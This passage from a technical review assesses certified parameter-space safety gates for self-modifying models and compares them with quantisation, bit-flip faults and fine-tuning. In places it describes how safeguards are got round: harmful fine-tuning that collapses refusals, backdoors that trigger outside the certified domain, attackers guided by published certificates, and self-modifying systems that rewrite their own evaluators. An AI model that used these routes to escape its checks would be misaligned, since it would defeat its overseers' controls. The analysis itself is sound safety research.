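One of the five obstacle runs accepted 6 unsafe models in 400 checks. Scrivens reports no false accepts in the other four, but he also gives an average of 1.4 per run with a standard deviation of 2.6. Six false accepts in one run and one in another would give exactly those figures, so probably only three of the five runs had none.

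Under the theorem, a valid ball contains no unsafe models. If both checks used the same test episodes, then in each false accept the score fell by at least the margin m over a distance of less than m/(2.5L), where L is the steepest sampled slope. The average slope over that distance was therefore more than 2.5L. Random probes in 496 dimensions would be expected to underestimate the slope in this way. The direction of the proposals also matters, because they followed the performance gradient, which in this task could lead towards the obstacles.

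The run in the table had no false accepts, but it too shows that the sampled slopes were too low. If the steepest sampled slope were the true maximum, a move inside the ball could use up at most 1/2.5, or 40%, of the margin. One move reduced the margin by 45%, from 0.029 to 0.016, and the next reduced it by 56%, to 0.007. The safety factor made up for the low slopes in those two moves, but it isn't guaranteed to do so every time.

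### The Qwen adapter

The largest experiment applied chaining to the Qwen adapter, which Scrivens trained for 200 steps. The radius was 1.0/90.59 = 0.0110, where 90.59 is the sum of the layers' estimated constants, including a safety factor of 5. The safety check used the list of ten adversarial prompts.

Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 left it, and each of the resulting models passed the ten-prompt test and became the centre of a new ball. The training loss fell from 9.64 to 1.75, and the number of steps per ball rose from 2.0 early on to 7.0 later. The chain needed 79% fewer safety checks than testing after every step. Scrivens estimates that this cut the checking time from 100 minutes to 21, although he lists a running time of under 13 minutes for the whole experiment.

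He also reports zero detected safety violations, but the 42 checks were on models that had left the ball. Apart from a check on the finished model, nobody tested the 158 models that the ball had accepted, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding a false accept.

The total distance travelled, 2.583, is 234 times the radius, which is too far for 42 moves of at most one radius each. The program may have compared each layer's change with the radius separately. A change of one radius in every layer has a total length of √28 ≈ 5.3 radii, close to the average of 5.6 radii per move. This would also explain why any early steps passed. An early AdamW step is about 0.056 long over the whole adapter, five times the radius, but only about 0.0106 long in each layer, which is within the radius. If so, dividing the margin by the sum of the layers' constants would be correct instead of too strict.

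In this experiment, unlike the controller chains, each new centre lay outside the previous ball. Its safety therefore depended entirely on the ten prompts.

Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack:

| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted by the ball | 158 | 151 |
| Safety checks | 42 | 49 |
| Models rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Fall in training loss | 81.8% | 69.1% |
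| Distance travelled | 2.583 | 2.093 |
| Score of the final model | 1.0 (safe) | 0.98 (unsafe) |

He concludes that the method works with any safety check, because a similar share of steps passed the ball's norm check both times. But the norm check doesn't use the model's replies, so the share would be similar even if the certificate were worthless.

The unsafe final model is a more serious problem. If the gate had worked as intended, this model would have either passed the 50-prompt check or been inside a ball around one that had. So either a ball contained an unsafe model, or the program continued training from models that had failed the check. Scrivens doesn't say which happened.

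#### What the margin should have been

The margin of 1.0 is the share of prompts that the model passed, not its distance from failure. The 50-prompt experiment counted a score of 0.98 as unsafe, so a single failed prompt breaks the specification. A model that passes all 50 is therefore only 0.02 from failure. With the same Lipschitz constants, the radius would be

$$r=\frac{0.02}{90.59}\approx 0.00022,$$

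which is 50 times smaller than the one he used. With ten prompts, the same rule gives 0.1/90.59 ≈ 0.0011. An early AdamW step changes each layer by about 48 times the 50-prompt radius, so early in training every step would need a full safety check and the ball would save nothing.

If the constants really limited the pass rate, a margin of 1.0 would guarantee only that the rate stayed above zero. A model that passed one prompt in ten would satisfy that guarantee.

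Even the smaller radii are not valid certificates, because a pass rate has no ordinary Lipschitz constant. Scrivens doesn't report which of the model's outputs his 28 constants describe. If they describe a smooth output such as the logits, the margin divided by them would have to be in logits too, not a pass rate.

### The case against learned gates

Scrivens uses certified balls in a broader argument about systems that modify themselves. At step n, the system proposes a change and a gate accepts or rejects it. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. He asks for two things:

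$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The first keeps the total risk finite, and the second prevents the gate from eventually rejecting almost everything. Scrivens argues that a learned classifier can't achieve both, while a ball test can. The proof about classifiers has four premises:

1. **Fixed distributions.** The gate sees a list of features for each proposal. Safe proposals produce features from a distribution P⁺ and unsafe ones from P⁻, and neither distribution changes over time.
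2. **Overlap.** Any set of features that has zero probability among unsafe proposals also has zero probability among safe ones.
3. **Limited evidence.** Let ℓ be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely a list of features is under P⁺ than under P⁻. The average of ℓ^α under P⁻ is finite for some sufficiently large α.
4. **Quickly falling risk.** The risk δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some c > 0 and p > 1.

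Let A be the set of features that the gate accepts at step n. Its probability under P⁺ is the integral of ℓ over A with respect to P⁻. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\frac1\alpha,\qquad C=\big(\mathbb{E}_{P^-}[\ell^{\alpha}]\big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In words, a gate that almost never accepts unsafe proposals can accept only a small share of the safe ones. Under the fourth premise, the right-hand side is at most a constant times 1/n^{pβ}. Its sum over n is finite whenever pβ > 1, and the third premise makes α large enough to meet this condition.

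For example, suppose the gate receives one number per proposal. The number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 for safe proposals and 0 for unsafe ones. Choosing α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. If the risk at step n is 0.01/n², the acceptance probabilities for safe proposals add up to at most 0.45. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over an infinite run.

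A ball test with a valid radius has δₙ = 0. If each proposal is a random change to the same centre, the test also has the same positive chance of accepting a safe proposal at every step, so both conditions hold.

Scrivens tested eighteen learned gates on the robot controller, and none met the two conditions. One reached 100% accuracy on its training data but made dozens of false accepts in 200 steps. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifiers he compared with the ball ran at roughly constant error rates, and any constant positive error rate breaks the first condition. The experiments didn't show what would happen if each gate became stricter over time.

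#### Scrivens's own exceptions

The most important exception is a risk that falls slowly but still has a finite sum, such as one proportional to 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier can then satisfy both conditions. So the impossibility holds only for risk schedules that fall fast enough, not for every schedule with a finite sum.

For other schedules, he relies on an upper bound for a finite number of steps. In the normal example above, a classifier with a total risk budget of 1 has acceptance probabilities that add up to at most 87 over a million steps. He compares this with 500,000 for the ball. That figure assumes the ball accepts half of the proposals, which requires them to be small enough to fit inside it.

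He lists several other cases that his argument doesn't cover:

- A classifier can separate safe and unsafe proposals perfectly.
- The parameters are discrete or rounded.
- The system is so far from any failure that all permitted changes are safe.
- The deployment is short and the risk budget generous.
- The developer restricts proposals in advance, for instance to a verified region, so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap.

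Scrivens also extends the theorem to distributions that change over time, if a single limit on the evidence holds at every step. He states the condition as p > α, but his proof requires p > α/(α − 1), the same condition as for fixed distributions.

### A ball test is also an accept-or-reject rule

Scrivens says that his inequality constrains any binary decision rule, however it was chosen. A ball test is such a rule, because it accepts θ if ‖θ − θ₀‖ < r and rejects it otherwise. If the inequality's premises held for the ball test, a false-accept rate of zero would force it to reject every safe proposal too. It accepts some safe proposals, so at least one premise must be false for it.

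That premise is overlap. A certified ball contains no unsafe models, so unsafe proposals land in it with probability zero. Gaussian proposals around the centre land in it with positive probability, and the ones that do are all safe. The ball is therefore the kind of set that the second premise rules out.

The problem arises even when no one has certified a ball. If the safety score is continuous and the centre has a positive margin, some small ball around the centre contains only safe models, so overlap fails in raw parameter space for every such task. Several of the eighteen learned gates received all 240 parameters as input, so the theorem doesn't show that those gates had to fail.

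Scrivens defends the premise by arguing that every neighbourhood in feature space contains features of both safe and unsafe models. That can be true if the features discard enough information. His smallest feature set has 13 numbers, such as the sizes of the weight matrices, and doesn't include the distance from θ₀. Adding that distance as a fourteenth feature would let an ordinary classifier reproduce the ball test.

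He also cites measurements showing that the average features of safe and unsafe proposals differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But two groups can have similar averages without overlapping. If all safe models were inside a ball and all unsafe ones were spread evenly around it, the averages would be identical, yet distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly.

With a certified ball, a proof with a valid Lipschitz constant can establish that the gate makes no errors on any model in the ball. A learned gate might also make no errors in some region, but its training results can't establish this for every model there. Scrivens makes a related point when he calls the constant's validity a falsifiable engineering question. However, the theorem doesn't show that the two kinds of gate face different mathematical limits when they have the same information.

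The experiments don't show a practical advantage on equal terms either. Scrivens compared the ball with other gates on the robot controller, using the same proposals with noise of 0.01 per parameter. The ball accepted nothing, while a safety shield with access to the full simulation scored 78 on his measure of safe acceptances, also with no false accepts. The ball accepted all 500 proposals only at the smaller noise of 0.00033, where practically every proposal fell inside it. If the certificate was valid, a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record there, and Scrivens himself lists this as a case in which no gate is needed.

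### Endless acceptance and endless improvement

The second condition counts accepted safe proposals, whether or not they improve anything, so a gate could satisfy it by accepting the same model forever. Every model accepted inside one ball is within r of θ₀. If performance changes by at most L_J per unit of distance, total improvement can't exceed L_J·r, even after infinitely many acceptances.

Improving the model further requires new balls, so the guarantee depends on an unlimited series of new verifications. A deterministic test on a fixed list of scenarios adds no statistical risk, but every verification that relies on samples has some chance of error. The sum of those chances must be finite, as Scrivens required for learned gates.

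Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, analyse a gate of this kind. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an idealised program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their gate replaces the proof with a statistical test of whether the new version scores higher than the old one. The kth test may wrongly accept a change that brings no improvement with probability at most

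$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These probabilities add up to δ, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most δ. The risk falls roughly as 1/k², which is within the range of Scrivens's theorem, but the gate doesn't have to stall. If the true improvement is μ on a score between 0 and 1, a test with n fresh comparisons accepts it with probability at least 1 − b when

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/b)}\right)^2.$$

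With δ = 0.05, b = 0.1 and an improvement of 0.1, the first test needs about 2,400 comparisons, the thousandth about 6,300 and the millionth about 10,000. This number rises slowly, and the gate can keep accepting 90% of improvements of that size.

This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem because the third premise fails. The tests collect more evidence over time, so good and bad changes become easier to tell apart. Wu and colleagues state that limited lifetime risk doesn't by itself imply stagnation, but they prove that it does under the stricter condition that no test result can ever be more than M times as likely for a good change as for a bad one. The chance of accepting a good change is then at most Mα_k, and the expected number of acceptances over the system's lifetime is at most Mδ.

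The gate protects only the score it measures. Wu and colleagues warn that the gate doesn't limit catastrophic losses, and that the system must not be able to rewrite its own evaluator. Their image-classifier experiment included only two attempted changes. The gate accepted the first, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, then rejected the second, whose measured effect was close to zero.

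Related work on AI agents also treats verification as the main constraint. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, lets agents change only a small adapter and the software around a frozen model, and counts each change against a fixed error budget. In tests on 52 programming tasks, the full system solved four more tasks than a control when both used one strong model, and five more when both used another. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools, and find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far such agents can improve.

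By the same accounting, ten prompts can establish little in a chain like Qwen's. Suppose each of the 42 verifications uses new prompts drawn at random from a wider population, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any error over the whole chain. Each verification can then have an error probability of at most about 0.12%. At that level, ten passes out of ten show only that the failure rate is below 49%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 670 passes in a row at every new centre.

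## Certified radii compared with rounding, faults, fine-tuning and attack

A certificate helps only if the changes a model actually undergoes stay inside the certified region, and for language models they rarely do. The comparisons below use Chen and colleagues' smoothing certificate for Qwen2.5-7B, which guarantees that the average safety rate of noisy copies stays at 50% or more up to a distance of 0.0038. Using 0.0116, the most favourable reading of their figures, would make little difference.

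### Rounding

Rounding moves each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If the spacing is Δ, no weight moves by more than Δ/2, and the errors spread almost evenly over that range. The average squared error is then

$$\frac1\Delta\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2}e^2\,de=\frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

Adding this up over d weights and taking the square root gives a total distance of about

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{12}}.$$

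*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scheme in which the spacing Δ is the largest absolute value in a layer divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1, where Q is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.07, then with 4 bits Δ is 0.07/7 = 0.01, and rounding moves a model with 7 billion weights by 0.01 × √(7,000,000,000/12) ≈ 242. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.00055 and the model moves by about 13. Both distances are thousands of times larger than 0.0038. Rounding would stay within 0.0038 only with 20 or more bits per weight, and developers usually release such models with 16 bits per weight.

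A box suits rounding much better than a ball, because rounding changes every weight only slightly. Suppose rounding to 4 bits changes each weight by at most 0.005, and one output unit receives 3,584 features of size 1. If everything before that unit stays fixed, rounding its weights can shift its output by at most 0.005 × 3,584 ≈ 18. A ball that contains every possible rounding error in a model with 7 billion weights needs a radius of 0.005 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 418. But that ball also contains models in which only this unit's weights change, by the full 418, which would shift its output by up to 418 × √3,584 ≈ 25,000.

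*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks against rounding in this way. The paper bounds the largest difference, over a finite dataset, between the original network and every rounded version whose spacing stays below a chosen limit. One method treats the problem as bilinear optimisation, because unknown weights multiply unknown features. A faster method uses interval arithmetic, which the paper also applies during training to make networks more tolerant of rounding. It reports useful accuracy guarantees for several architectures on small image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Its bounds also cover rounding of the inputs and the values passed between layers, which a certificate for parameters alone does not.

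Two other groups check the rounded network itself. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) train and verify the low-bit network, because a network with proven robustness to input changes can lose it after rounding. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) calculate the highest confidence that an input can have if the original and rounded networks might label it differently. Both networks must give the same label to any input with higher confidence, so a correction system has to deal only with the rest.

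The obvious choice for a developer who publishes a single rounded copy is to test that copy. A box is useful when other people will round the model in ways the developer can't predict. Even then, some rounding methods adjust the remaining weights to compensate for earlier errors, which can move a weight by more than Δ/2 and out of the box.

### Memory faults

A flipped bit has the opposite shape to a rounding error, because it changes one weight a lot and leaves the others alone. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight turns a stored value of 85 into −43. That is a change of 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight in the layer. For the 7-billion-weight model above:

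| Change | Total distance | Largest change to one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 242 | 0.005 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 13 | 0.0003 |
| One flipped sign bit in the 8-bit copy | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The flip is 190 times smaller than the 8-bit rounding error in the 2-norm, but about 250 times larger in the largest-entry norm. Flips can be far larger in floating-point formats, where changing one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷, a change too large for any useful ball or box to cover.

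A single fault can also affect many parts of a network. Wurm notes that a fault corrupts a stored parameter, so if a convolutional layer uses one weight at many positions, the fault appears at all of them. If many weights share an entry in a lookup table, a fault in that entry changes them all.

A box wide enough to allow a flip in every weight would let the weights take almost any values. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by certifying many narrow regions. In each region, one parameter takes the values that flipped bits could give it, and all the others stay fixed. Their program, BFAVerifier, first uses linear bounds to estimate how each range of values affects the network's output. It then passes the parameters it could not prove safe to an exact solver. Given enough time, the solver either proves the network safe or finds a harmful flip.

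The tests covered digit classifiers and small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each task was to determine whether a fault in any single parameter could break the specification for one image or one safety property. A fault was one flipped bit for the six small digit networks in the table, and up to one, two or four flipped bits for the other networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful fault found | Out of time |
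|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Six small digit networks, 8-bit | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 100 units | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of 100 units | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

A network can fail even if flips in almost all its parameters are harmless. In one digit-recognition network with 52,460 parameters, the first stage ruled out harmful flips in 99.9% of them on average, but all 20 test images had a harmful flip among the rest. An operator can still use the list of remaining parameters to protect those few with extra error correction.

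The method would be hard to extend to language models. For the two larger digit networks, the first stage took about 12 minutes per image when the image was fixed and 34 minutes when it could also change slightly. The team also tried networks with up to 6.06 million parameters, but sampled at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer, so those results don't certify whole networks. If two parameters could be faulty at once, the network with 129,900 parameters would have 8.4 billion possible pairs.

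A server can protect stored weights more simply by regularly comparing their checksum with one recorded when the model passed its tests, and reloading the weights if the two differ. A certificate would then matter mainly in the time between a fault and the next comparison.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

In Bansal and colleagues' watermark experiments, attempts to remove the watermark soon moved the parameters outside the certified ball, which had a radius of about 1. The first epoch (one pass through the training data) moved them by 1.6 to 2.9 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 18 to 20 at 0.001.

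Chen and colleagues measured the distance between Qwen2.5-7B and several related models. Alpaca is a public dataset of instructions and answers.

| Model compared with Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| After brief fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 | 19 |
| After fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 66 |
| After fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 830 |
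| Its own pretrained version, before chat training | 26 | 6,800 |
| Official version for long documents | 152 | 40,000 |

All of these models lie outside the certified region. A single training step can leave it. At the higher Alpaca learning rate of 0.00001, an early AdamW step is about 0.84 long, or 220 times the certified distance.

The paper says that common fine-tuning stays within the "basin", the region in which random noise leaves a model's abilities intact, because it moves the parameters less than the typical length of the noise (about 251). One of the paper's examples contradicts this, since a distilled reasoning model lies 359 from the maths model it started from. The comparison also ignores the direction of the changes, so it doesn't show that they are harmless.

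### A ceiling on every radius

Better mathematics can enlarge certified radii, but only up to the distance from the centre to the nearest unsafe model. If an attack finds an unsafe model at distance ρ, every ball of radius ρ or more around that centre contains it, so no sound method can certify such a ball for the same norm and specification.

The bit-flip results give such upper bounds on the safe radius. In each of the 69 failures among the small digit networks, flipping one bit changes one parameter by at most slightly more than the largest value in its layer. The safe radius around that network must be smaller than this amount in both the 2-norm and the largest-entry norm.

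For Qwen, the ceiling may be very low. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model at distance 0.071 refused harmful requests. If it counts as unsafe, no certificate for the ordinary model can reach 0.071, which is only 19 times the current distance. The two Alpaca models, at 0.25 and 3.14, would then lie outside every ball that anyone could certify, and so would a 4-bit copy. These models might all be safe, but a ball large enough to include them would also include the harmful one. (The smoothing certificate describes noisy copies, so its own ceiling depends on how noisy copies of the harmful model behave.)

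Getting around this ceiling requires either a region of a different shape, such as a box with tight limits on the most sensitive weights, or a model trained to be further from the nearest unsafe model.

### Refusals along different directions

Early measurements overstated how robust refusal training is. In 2024, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* changed each layer of four chat models by a random amount proportional to the size of the layer's weights. It found safety basins, which are regions around the original model where refusal rates stay level before dropping abruptly at the edge.

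The team also scored each model by how safe it stayed, on average, as its parameters moved in random directions. LLaMA2 scored 85 out of 100 and Vicuna 73. Fine-tuning on the same small harmful dataset raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.2% to 85% for LLaMA2 and from 2.5% to 89% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score resisted slightly better, but a wide basin in random directions gave very little protection against fine-tuning. When the training data also included safe replies to harmful requests, compliance stayed at or below 1.3%.

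Along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, the basin is the stretch where the model stays safe. The team's claim that harmful fine-tuning drags a model out of its basin therefore describes the loss of safety without explaining it.

Chen and colleagues found that real fine-tuning falls between random directions and the worst-case ones that wrecked every ability at once. They scaled the directions so that the same setting meant the same distance:

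- **Random.** Qwen's safety score stayed perfect up to a change of about 0.001 per weight, a total distance of 84.
- **Towards the official long-document version.** The result looked much like a random direction.
- **Towards the model fine-tuned on Alpaca.** The safe region was narrower and had steeper edges.
- **Towards the model fine-tuned on harmful data.** Refusals collapsed quickly, while other abilities survived.

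They also followed directions computed from two sets of coding examples, one with secure code and one with hidden vulnerabilities. The safe region was much narrower for the insecure code, but a developer who tested only general knowledge would miss this because general knowledge survived equally well along both directions.

They argue that random noise gives an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning. Their measurements on their own small GPT-2 model don't support this when noise and fine-tuning move the parameters the same distance. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text moved the parameters only about 0.56 but raised the model's loss on its original training data from 3.05 to 3.51. Random noise had to move them about 200, roughly 350 times as far, to do the same damage.

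However, the same fine-tuning distance harmed the version trained with random noise less, raising its loss only from 3.11 to 3.15. Tolerance to noise can therefore be a sign of tolerance to fine-tuning, even though noise distances and fine-tuning distances are not comparable.

### Who can keep a model inside the ball

The practical value of a certificate depends on who controls the weights.

An owner who trains the model can enforce the limit by projecting every update back into the region. The guarantee then holds whatever the training data contain, but the model may learn very little. Shrinking the Alpaca change from a length of 3.14 to 0.0038 would keep only about 0.1% of it. Ball chaining would give the model more room, but is worthwhile only if each ball has space for several useful steps.

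A company that hosts fine-tuned models for customers can measure the size of each update before serving the model. This takes little compute and doesn't require inspecting the customer's data. If the update is inside the ball, the company doesn't need to test the certified behaviour again; otherwise, it needs to run a full safety test. With current radii, every fine-tuned model in Chen and colleagues' table would need the full test.

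The host has to measure the distance from the verified centre, not from the customer's previous version, or a long series of small updates could move the model any distance from that centre. It also has to control the rest of the system. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* found that removing the default system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, cut an early Mistral model's safety score from 74 to 21 with no change to the weights. If the operating domain includes only prompts with those instructions, the certificate does not cover the model without them.

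Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep training them until they leave the ball, and the developer may never see the result. The certificate remains true but does not prevent this. A cooperative user could check the distance from the original weights, or use a cryptographic proof to show others that it is small, but someone who wants to remove the safeguards has no reason to do either.

### Does certification make a model secure?

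Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They write about changes to inputs, but most of their argument also applies to changes to parameters.

An image that an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. Similarly, someone could plant a backdoor that responds only to prompts outside the operating domain and then obtain a sound certificate for the altered model.

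Attackers also don't have to keep their changes small in the chosen norm. Cullen and colleagues give the example of rotated images, which a certificate for small pixel changes is unlikely to cover. The problem is worse for parameters. Limiting pixel changes makes some sense because a person might notice larger ones, but nobody using a chatbot can see that its weights have moved by a distance of 3. A limit on that distance therefore constrains an attacker only if someone measures it.

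They add that attackers can learn from a published certificate where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A developer who trusts the word "guaranteed" may also neglect other protections.

A certificate still rules out accidents from any fault, software error or update that leaves the model inside the ball. This benefits small controllers and classifiers, where some certified regions are large enough to matter. For Qwen, the certified distance is too short to cover even one sign-bit flip of the size calculated above.

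A certificate also sets a minimum size for any successful attack. Bansal and colleagues use this to estimate the attacker's effort. If each step of plain gradient descent has a learning rate of η and the gradient is never longer than L, a step covers at most ηL, so leaving a ball of radius ε takes at least ε/(ηL) steps. (They call this an upper bound on the number of steps, but it is a lower bound.)

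That minimum is often too small to deter an attacker. Raising the learning rate tenfold moved the CIFAR-10 classifier's parameters about seven times as far in one epoch of fine-tuning, with no extra training steps. Cullen and colleagues describe the size of a certified region as a proxy for an attacker's effort, but they warn that this proxy fails when attackers can use the certificate to guide their search.

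The minimum distance matters more when an attacker can't choose how far to move the parameters. If a host refuses to serve any model outside a sound ball without a full safety test, a malicious customer can't break the certified behaviour with an update that stays inside the ball, however carefully they choose the training data. They would have to get a larger change past the full test, or find a harmful prompt that the certificate doesn't cover.
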